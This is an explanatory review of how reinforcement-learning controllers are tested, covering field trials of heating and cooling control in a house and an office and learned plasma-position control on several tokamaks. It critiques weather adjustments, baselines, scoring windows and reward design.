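*Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) shows why energy and discomfort should be reported together. It tested four versions of a controller on a simulated office, before and after changing two constants in their starting model of the building. In the heating tests, the change would have looked like an improvement on energy alone, because each version used 0.68 to 0.99 times as much energy as before. But each version also had 1.5 to 3.8 times as much thermal discomfort.

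### A field comparison in one house

Earlier peer-reviewed trials of reinforcement learning in homes totaled only 43 days, according to Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*. They tested two controllers for about a month each in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana with a heat pump and an electric backup heater. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day.

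The first controller used model predictive control (MPC). Every hour, it used a model of the house to find the best heating plan for the next 24 hours, then carried out only the first hour of that plan. Engineers fitted the model in advance and left it fixed. The reinforcement learning (RL) controller planned in much the same way, but it had learned its model and its weights for energy and comfort from a month of thermostat records. It kept updating both, usually once a night, so the trial measured a controller that was still learning. Neither controller could set the thermostat below 17 °C.

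The baseline, an ordinary thermostat, alternated with MPC during the winter of 2022–23. RL ran two years later, in January and February 2025. The comparison between MPC and the thermostat is therefore stronger than the one between RL and the thermostat, because any change in the house or its occupants between the two winters would make RL look better or worse. The table covers only days on which one controller ran for at least 20 hours. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

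| Measure | Thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of data | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Saving, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Highest PPD | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% |

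### Adjusting savings for the weather

A mild month makes any heating controller look efficient. To correct for this, Mulayim and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily electricity use under each controller:

$$E \approx \beta\,(x - x_0)$$

Here $x$ is the day's average outdoor temperature, $x_0$ is the temperature at which heating use reaches zero, and $\beta$ is the change in electricity use per degree. All three lines use the same $x_0$, 9.78 °C, so the relative saving doesn't depend on outdoor temperature and equals $1 - \beta_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{baseline}}$. The slopes were −5.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per degree for the thermostat, −4.29 for MPC and −4.14 for RL. At a daily average of 0 °C, predicted use is 51.4, 42.0 and 40.5 kWh, respectively.

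This adjustment counts all the energy a controller saves by letting the house cool down. Mulayim and colleagues therefore repeated the fit with the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature as $x$, which leaves only the savings from running the equipment more efficiently. MPC then saved more than RL, though the difference was not statistically significant in either analysis. RL's saving fell from 20.9% to 8.0%, so more than half of the original saving seems to have come from a colder house.

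Using one $x_0$ for every controller also assumes that the percentage saved is the same in all weather. But a house kept 1.6 °C cooler saves roughly the same amount of heat every day, so the percentage saved is larger on mild days, when the house needs less heating. Combining the second fit with the average indoor temperatures suggests that RL would save about 23% on a day at 0 °C and 15% at −10 °C, and that MPC would save about 18% and 15%. The headline savings therefore depend partly on the weather during the trial.

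The baseline also slightly favored both controllers, because the thermostat kept the house at 19.9 °C, while the occupants' preferred temperature averages 19.5 °C over a day. A cheap programmable thermostat that followed the night setting would probably have achieved some of the same saving. It would have been a useful second baseline, like droop control in the voltage tests.

### Comfort in the house

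Practitioners usually accept a PPD of up to 10%. MPC was just within this limit on average and RL was above it. Mulayim and colleagues held clothing and activity constant when calculating PPD, so it depends only on indoor temperature and doesn't add independent evidence about how the occupants felt.

The paper doesn't report degree-hours, but the average temperatures give a lower bound. Under RL, the house averaged 1.2 °C below the preferred temperature, or at least 29 degree-hours a day. For MPC, the bound is about 10 degree-hours a day. The true totals could be higher, because warm hours offset cold ones in an average.

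The occupants could also fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times in the month with RL. The paper gives no count for MPC. The first report came on the second day, when the house got cold, and the controller then gave more weight to comfort. The other two came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that hour. Degree-hours below the preferred temperature would not capture that discomfort, so complaints are worth recording separately.

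A tester who read the reward function instead of measuring the temperature would have expected RL to keep the house much warmer than it did. The reward function included a penalty of $3 for each degree-hour away from the preferred temperature and $0.15 for each kWh. On one cold day, RL kept the house 1 to 2 °C too cool and used 79.4 kWh, compared with 92.9 kWh on a similar day with the thermostat. That saved about $2 of electricity, but the penalty for a full day at 1 °C below the preferred temperature is $72. The penalty for peak power, at $0.80 per kilowatt, is too small to explain the gap. A more likely reason is that a simpler formula chose the actions. The reward only adjusted the formula's weights, and most of them were still changing when the trial ended.

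### Chosen and executed actions

Both controllers planned how much power the heat pump should use, but the thermostat accepted only a target temperature in steps of half a degree. The software sent the temperature planned for the next hour, rounded to the nearest step, and the thermostat controlled when the heat pump ran. The thermostat's sensor was in a different place from the one the controllers used, so it often stopped the heating early, and the heat pump used less electricity than the RL controller had planned.

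When a thermostat overrides a learning controller, the controller can learn an inaccurate model of the heat pump. Suppose the controller plans to run the heat pump at 3 kilowatts for an hour and predicts that the house will warm by 1 °C. The thermostat stops the heat pump after 20 minutes, so average power over the hour is 1 kilowatt and the house warms by only 0.3 °C. If the training data pair the planned 3 kilowatts with the measured 0.3 °C, the updated model will greatly underestimate how much the heat pump warms the house. Pairing the 0.3 °C with the 1 kilowatt actually used avoids this error.

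The RL updates compared measured temperatures with planned ones, so this problem could affect them. During the trial, one learned value drifted so far that sunshine cooled the house in the model. Mulayim and colleagues think the mismatch may have contributed to the drift, as may the fact that they never deliberately varied the heating to get more informative data.

Lost commands have a similar effect. If a command never reaches the thermostat, MPC loses an hour of control but its model stays the same. RL may record the command as carried out and learn from an action that was never taken. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using that hour for training.

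The mismatch also affects the evaluation. When the thermostat stops early, the house uses less energy and gets colder, and both effects are counted as the controller's even though it planned neither. Under the 20-hour rule, up to four hours of a day's energy use could also come from a different controller. Testers can later separate these effects from the controller's own if they record the planned power, the setting sent, the setting the thermostat confirmed and the power used.

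### Engineering effort

Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing RL in another house would take six engineer-days and MPC nine, including four days for sensors and connections in each case. They base the other two days for RL on experience with a simulated BOPTEST building, so the one-third reduction in installation time is an informed guess rather than a result of the trial.

The time actually spent doesn't show the same advantage. MPC took about 190 student-days, but 150 of those were spent on infrastructure that RL later reused. Without that infrastructure, MPC took 40 days and RL about 45, although RL's total includes redesigning the algorithm. Failures in outside software or sensors also interrupted RL five times. RL lost about seven days of operation, and each failure took between half a day and two days to fix.

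Engineering effort matters because one engineer-day can cost more than $1,000, as much as a typical home's energy savings over several years. If the estimate is right, the three days saved would be worth far more to a homeowner than the difference between 18% and 21% energy savings.

### The two-month office trial

Evidence from real buildings is scarce. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, cite an earlier survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tried it in a real building. They also warn against comparing published savings that were measured against different baselines. These savings range from 5–12% of heating energy in one study to 20–70% of energy cost in another. Comfort results are just as hard to compare because studies report different measures.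 One reports a temperature effect of less than 0.5 °C, another a temperature within 1.2 °C of the target, and a third a predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants (PPD) below 10%.

Their review describes a two-month trial in which a learned controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The trial's own paper, *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024), describes a narrower test. It took place in one 23-square-metre office in a Swiss research building, where chilled water in the ceiling cools the room. The controller adjusted the water valve every five minutes and had trained in a simple simulator based on measurements from the same office.

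The 68% refers to temperature violations. For each day, Silvestri and colleagues added up the degrees by which the office was outside 22–24 °C during working hours (7 a.m. to 9 p.m., Monday to Saturday), then adjusted the total for the weather. The result is equivalent to degree-hours, so it doesn't show how large the worst violation was. Training used the square of the deviation, so 5 °C for two hours counted five times as much as 1 °C for ten. "Energy" here means the cooling that the ceiling delivered to the room, not the electricity needed to chill the water.

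The rule-based controller ran for only six days of the two months, from June 24 to 29, 2023, and one of those was a Sunday, when the office counted as empty. One version of the learned controller ran from July 1 to 19. The building's operators then lowered the water temperature, which raised the available cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts, and a second version ran until August 21. Silvestri and colleagues excluded a period when the ventilation was off and days with 2.5 hours or more of lost connection, during which the building reverted to its default controller.

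The first version is the fairer comparison because it had the same cooling power as the rule-based controller. It reduced violations by 69% and cooling by 9%. The second version also kept the temperature much closer to the range, but it used more cooling, and some of its success may be due to the colder water.

The weather adjustment is weaker than the one in the house trial. Silvestri and colleagues multiplied each day's violations and cooling by

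$$\eta = \frac{\text{average outdoor temperature}}{\text{that day's temperature}} \times \frac{\text{average sunshine}}{\text{that day's sunshine}}$$

so that hot, sunny days count for less. This assumes a relationship instead of estimating it from the data. If the average day has 20 °C and 200 watts of sunshine per square metre, a day with 15 °C and 100 watts has its violations multiplied by 2.67. In Fahrenheit, the same day would get a factor of 2.31, although the weather is identical.

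The size of the improvement is another reason for caution, because in simulation the learned controller had reduced violations by only 20% to 26% relative to three rule-based controllers, including the one in the trial. The office may have suited it better than the simulator did, but the baseline data covered at most five working days, so a few unusual afternoons in June could also account for much of the difference. Alternating the two controllers throughout July and August, as Mulayim and colleagues did with MPC and the thermostat, would have exposed both to similar weather.

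## Holding plasma in position in a fusion device: overshoot, settling and effort

The plasma in a fusion device moves faster the further it has drifted and can hit the wall within milliseconds, whereas a house can stay a degree off its target temperature for hours without harm. Testers therefore need to know how quickly a plasma controller corrects an error and how much control effort the correction takes.

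### Why elongated plasma is unstable

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. A plasma holds its heat better if its cross-section is taller than wide. Coils above and below the plasma stretch it by carrying current in the same direction as the plasma does, because parallel currents attract. The two pulls cancel midway between the coils. If the plasma drifts up, the upper pull gets stronger and the lower one weaker, so the plasma moves up further. *Axisymmetric Control in Tokamaks* (Humphreys, 1991) traces this instability to the field that elongates the plasma.

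Without control, a small displacement $z_0$ grows exponentially:

$$z(t) = z_0\,e^{\gamma t}$$

The metal wall slows the growth because a moving plasma induces currents in the wall that push back until electrical resistance makes them fade. *Feedback control of vertical instability in TNS*, a study of a planned tokamak, puts the growth rate $\gamma$ at about 100,000 per second without these currents and about 100 with them.

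The growth rate also rises with elongation, the ratio of the plasma's height to its width. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained controllers in a simulator and ran them on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. The table shows how long an uncontrolled plasma would take to drift from 1 mm to 50 mm off target at the growth rates from that paper and the TNS study.

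| Case | Growth rate (per second) | Time from 1 mm to 50 mm |
|---|---|---|
| TNS, no wall currents | 100,000 | 0.04 ms |
| TNS, with wall currents | 100 | 39 ms |
| TCV, elongation 1.44 | 150 | 26 ms |
| TCV, elongation 1.9 | 1,400 | 2.8 ms |

TCV's controller acts every 0.1 ms, so in the last case it has about 28 decisions in which to stop the drift.

### What a lost plasma does to the machine

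Physicists call the loss of vertical control a vertical displacement event. It usually ends in a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma and its current. *Disruption Modelling for Engineering and Physics Design of Tokamak Energy ST-E1* (2025) describes two sources of force. The collapsing current induces currents throughout the vessel, and on JET, a large tokamak in Britain, these produced forces of up to several meganewtons (one meganewton is the weight of about 100 tonnes). Where the plasma touches the wall, part of its current also flows through the metal and causes strong, uneven local forces.

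The heat can do as much damage. In *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events*, Artola, Redl and colleagues (2026) expect these events to be the worst disruptions for the wall if nothing is done to soften them, because most of the energy flows along magnetic field lines into narrow areas instead of spreading out as radiation. They studied two such events on JET. One plasma held 0.21 megajoules of heat and melted nothing, while the other held 2.2 megajoules, along with about four times the magnetic energy, and melted wall tiles and released droplets of beryllium. Testers should therefore count the lost plasmas and record how much energy each one held.

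EXL-50U is a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 95 of 251 recent discharges (plasma pulses), or 38%, ended in a disruption. Vertical displacement caused 77% of these disruptions.

### The EXL-50U measures

EXL-50U normally uses a PID controller, which reacts to the position error, its sum over time and its rate of change. Xing and colleagues trained a neural network to do the same job. It receives the plasma's vertical position and sets the voltage on one coil. In simulation, they compared both controllers with a third, LQR, which uses a simplified model of the plasma to balance error against voltage.

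With $e(t)$ as the distance between the plasma's position and its target, they used four measures:

- Settling time is the first moment, from 10 ms onwards, at which the error is at most 5 mm and stays there for 20 ms.
- Time-weighted absolute error is $\int_0^T t\,|e(t)|\,dt$, so an error counts more the later it occurs.
- Peak error is the largest $|e(t)|$. Xing and colleagues call it overshoot, although it matches neither the control-engineering nor the safe-learning sense of that word.
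- Actuator effort is the root-mean-square voltage, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T V(t)^2\,dt}$.

The simulator used data from real discharges and updated its model of the plasma every 10 ms. Xing and colleagues trained the learned controller on one discharge and tested it on another. In the test, the target rose from 0 to 50 mm, stayed there and returned to 0, all within 250 ms. They also tested versions of LQR and the learned controller with an integral term, which adds up past errors so that the correction grows while an offset persists.

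| Controller | Settling time (ms) | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Average error, weighted by time (mm) | Peak error (mm) | Effort (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 | 6.67 | 2.1 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| LQR | never | 96.07 | 30.7 | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned | 10 | 14.14 | 4.5 | 36.8 | 24.4 |
| LQR with integral | 79 | 9.20 | 2.9 | 37.9 | 36.8 |
| Learned with integral | 19 | 3.06 | 1.0 | 36.8 | 30.3 |

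The fourth column isn't in the paper. It divides the time-weighted error by $T^2/2$, which turns it into an average in millimetres.

### Fast settling with a larger error

The learned controller settled in 10 ms, compared with 77 ms for PID, and used about a third less voltage, but its time-weighted error was twice as large. This may be because its average error was 4.5 mm, just inside the 5 mm settling band, so it could settle early and then stay several millimetres off target. PID took longer to enter the band but then came closer to the target. With a 3 mm band, PID might have settled faster than the learned controller.

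The 10 ms is also the lowest score the definition allows, so the controller may have settled sooner. Because the rule requires only 20 ms within the band, a controller can count as settled and then leave the band. A stricter rule would require the error to stay within the band until the end of the test, or at least until the target next moves.

Time weighting has the opposite weakness, because it gives almost no weight to large early errors. An error of 38 mm that lasts for the first 5 ms adds 0.05 to the score, in the table's units. The same error in the last 5 ms adds 4.7, about 99 times as much. This weighting suits a machine that needs long, steady operation, but an early swing can end a discharge before the later errors matter.

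Peak error should catch such a swing, but here it may depend little on the controller. The learned controller peaked at 36.8 mm with and without the integral term, and PID and LQR with an integral term, two different designs, both peaked at 37.9 mm. The learned controller's peak also can't have occurred between 10 and 30 ms, when its error was at most 5 mm. The most likely explanation is that these peaks mostly reflect how far the plasma was from its target at the start, before any controller could move it. In simulations of four discharges, the learned controller with an integral term had peaks from 6.2 to 48.3 mm, while its time-weighted error varied only from 2.01 to 3.06. Reporting the starting error and the largest error after the first recovery separately would show whether this explanation is right.

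Effort matters because the power supply has a limit, 190 volts in these simulations, and a controller that has reached it can't apply more voltage however far the plasma drifts. The root-mean-square voltage doesn't show how close a controller came to that limit. It is 24 volts for a run at a constant 24 volts, but also for a run at 0 volts with a single 4 ms burst at 190 volts. Agyei and colleagues therefore also list the maximum control value and a measure of how quickly the signal changes. They also measure robustness by how much stronger the controller's response could become, and how much more its signals could be delayed, before the system becomes unstable. Extra delay is especially dangerous when the plasma's error keeps growing in the meantime. Xing and colleagues included a measurement delay of 1 ms but did not report how much more each controller could tolerate.

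The learned controller with an integral term beat PID on all four measures. However, the PID controller in this comparison had an integral time of 5 ms, compared with 0.4 ms in the settings that Xing and colleagues describe as identical to the experimental ones. It therefore reacted 12.5 times more weakly to accumulated error. A PID controller with the machine's own settings would be a fairer baseline.

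Xing and colleagues also had to adjust the simulator to match the machine. For two discharges, they multiplied the simulated position by 2.6 and 2.3 and added noise. Without these changes, one of the simulated plasmas tended to swing far off target or escape, although the real one had done neither. They used a factor of 1.2 when comparing the controllers. The differences between controllers are therefore more credible than the exact distances in millimetres.

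Xing and colleagues also combined the four measures in a chart on which each controller gets a score from 0 (the worst result in the comparison) to 1 (the best). LQR's very large error stretches this scale so much that the twofold difference in time-weighted error between PID and the learned controller shrinks to at most 0.08 points. Leaving out LQR, which failed, would make the difference much easier to see.

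### A reward that ignores the path

The reward used in training can't replace these measures. At each step, the learned controller earned the amount by which it had reduced the distance $|Z|$ from the target position:

$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$$

Over an episode, each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = |Z_0| - |Z_T|$$

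Without discounting, two completed runs with the same start and end therefore have the same return, regardless of the peak in between. Speed does not affect the return either, because closing a 4 mm gap adds 4 mm to it whether the controller does so immediately or at the last step.

Discounting changes this. With a discount factor $\gamma$ (unrelated to the growth rate above), the return becomes

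$$|Z_0| - \gamma^{T-1}|Z_T| - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}|Z_t|$$

The last term is a small penalty for every step spent away from the target. It weights early errors most, the reverse of the time-weighted error in the tests. Like summed excess, it depends on the total distance over time, not specifically on the peak.

Early termination makes a bigger difference. Training episodes ended as soon as the plasma was 50 mm from the target. A run that ends this way finishes with the plasma out of position, and the controller has no chance to recover the lost reward. The next table shows four invented runs. It uses a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, because Xing and colleagues don't give theirs.

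| Distance from target at each step (mm) | Return without discounting | Return with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20, 40, 20, 0 | 20 | 19.40 |
| 20, 49, 20, 0 | 20 | 19.31 |
| 20, 50 (episode ends) | −30 | −30 |

Reaching 49 mm instead of 40 barely lowers the return, but one more millimetre lowers it by about 49. The controller thus has a strong incentive to stay within 50 mm but very little to keep its peaks well below that. A high return therefore doesn't show whether the controller would still be safe if the real wall were closer than the simulation assumes, or if the real plasma grew less stable as it moved.

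This reward may also have contributed to the learned controller's lasting offset, because the penalty for staying 4 mm from the target is only 0.04 mm per step at this discount factor. Differences between the training and test discharges are another possible cause. The reward contains no voltage term, so the low effort was a by-product of training, and a retrained controller might use more.

Degrave and colleagues used a different kind of reward on TCV. Their controllers received more reward at every step the closer the plasma was to its targets, and a large penalty if the run ended early. A long deviation from the targets therefore always lowered the return.

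### Tests on the machine

Xing and colleagues then let the learned controller take over from PID during real discharges. It kept the plasma stable for its full allotted time in more than ten of them. By the formula for clean test runs, ten successes are still compatible with losing the plasma in about one discharge in four.

In seven discharges, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm both in the last 100 ms under PID (450 to 550 ms after the start) and in the first 100 ms under the learned controller (550 to 650 ms). The learned controller used less voltage in all seven.

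If each controller were equally likely to use less voltage, the chance of the learned controller using less all seven times would be 1 in 128, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The fixed order is harder to rule out, because PID always went first. The learned controller always took over a plasma that PID had already been holding near its target, and by then the plasma may have needed less correction. Letting the learned controller go first in half the discharges would separate the effect of the controller from the effect of the order.

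The seven-discharge comparison also stops just before operators ramp down the plasma current, when conditions get harder. In one discharge, the ramp-down began at 650 ms and the learned controller stayed in charge until 750 ms. During that time, the plasma drifted from its target and oscillated more and more. Xing and colleagues mark this period on their graph and attribute the behaviour to the growing difference between the plasma and the model used in training. Every planned discharge has to end with a ramp-down, so if a controller can't manage one, another has to take over before the ramp-down starts.

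The plasma also made large movements after the learned controller's period of control ended. Xing and colleagues don't attribute these movements to the learned controller, which is reasonable if another controller caused them. But a controller can also hand over a plasma that is already moving fast. Recording the plasma's position and speed at the handover would show whether the next controller could reasonably have been expected to hold it in place.

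None of this shows whether the learned controller reduces disruptions. The 38% disruption rate comes from earlier discharges without it, and Xing and colleagues did not measure the rate with it. Windows of 100 or 200 ms are too short to measure it, because a disruption can happen at any point in a discharge. If the true rate halved to 19%, detecting the change would take roughly 85 full discharges with each controller (at 5% significance and 80% power). Even perfect vertical control would not have prevented the 22 disruptions with other causes, which occurred in about 9% of the 251 discharges.

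### How the scoring window changes the result

Results on other tokamaks also depend on which milliseconds are scored. Suppose the plasma is 30 mm off target for the first 50 ms of a run, 1 mm off for the next 100 ms and 10 mm off for the last 100 ms. The average error is 10.4 mm over the whole run, but 1 mm if the first 50 ms and last 100 ms are left out.

In their basic test on TCV, Degrave and colleagues scored the learned controller over almost the whole period it was in control, including the ramp-down. The root-mean-square error of the plasma's boundary was 0.75 cm overall, against a goal of 2 cm. They also gave separate figures for two phases of the discharge, which makes it harder to miss poor control in one phase because of good control in another. Their method of locating the boundary is typically accurate to about 1 cm, so differences of a few millimetres between controllers may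 not be real.

A later TCV experiment shows that an accuracy score can improve even in a run where the plasma is lost. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained a controller to place the plasma's X-points more accurately. These are points where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out. The error was 1.74 cm, down from 3.66 cm in an earlier experiment. But 0.58 seconds after the controller took over, growing vertical oscillations ended in a disruption. The error covers only the time before the plasma was lost, so it does not reflect the loss. Reports that give such an average should also give the survival time and the planned duration.

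Tracey and colleagues also found that a controller that does better in simulation can do worse on the machine. On a simpler task, a stricter reward reduced the simulated boundary error from 0.35 to 0.18 cm. On TCV, the controller trained with the less strict reward had an error of 0.70 cm, and the one trained with the stricter reward had an error of 0.86 cm. The latter's error was low at first and then grew. They suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter reward may have made the controller less tolerant of this.

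In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They scored the last 100 ms under the controller in 11 discharges, to leave out transient effects. In most cases the plasma's centre was within 0.7 cm of its target. This is a good measure of steady accuracy, but it doesn't capture settling time or the largest error on the way to the target.

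A separate, faster control loop can also help hold the plasma's vertical position on DIII-D, so some results may reflect the learned controller and the fast loop together, as with a robot and its safety filter. In one discharge, Subbotin and colleagues switched the fast loop off after 3 seconds, and control was just as good until the end. This is evidence that the learned controller can work without the fast loop, although it comes from a single discharge.

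The same discharge shows why position error and effort aren't enough to judge safety. The plasma's centre stayed on target, but its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to higher plasma pressure and to the controller using 15% less total coil current, which together let the plasma expand. If a table had left out the distance to the wall, the lower effort would have looked like an advantage.

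Elongation also needs its own measure. When Degrave and colleagues specified only the plasma's position and current, their controller made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This was a sensible solution to the task as stated, but it gave up the better heat retention that is the reason for elongating the plasma.

The definition of success can matter as much as the window. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) simulated the start of a discharge on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, with 1,024 different targets. The controller had to detach the plasma from the inner wall and hold it in its new shape until 1.2 seconds had passed.

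| Target current | Detached the plasma | Held it for at least 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 67% | 58% |

Adishchev and colleagues count a run as a success if the plasma detaches, which gives a success rate of 86%. For an operator who needs the plasma to last, the relevant figure is 58%. The breakdown by current is more useful than either figure because it shows where the controller fails. Adishchev and colleagues believe some of the high-current targets may be impossible without extra heating, in which case no controller could have reached them.

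Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers, although trained to avoid disruptions, are not guaranteed to do so. For machines that can't tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown system. With such a backup, the learned controller may never be running when a plasma is lost, so testers should count each takeover by the backup as a failure of the learned controller and record when it happened.
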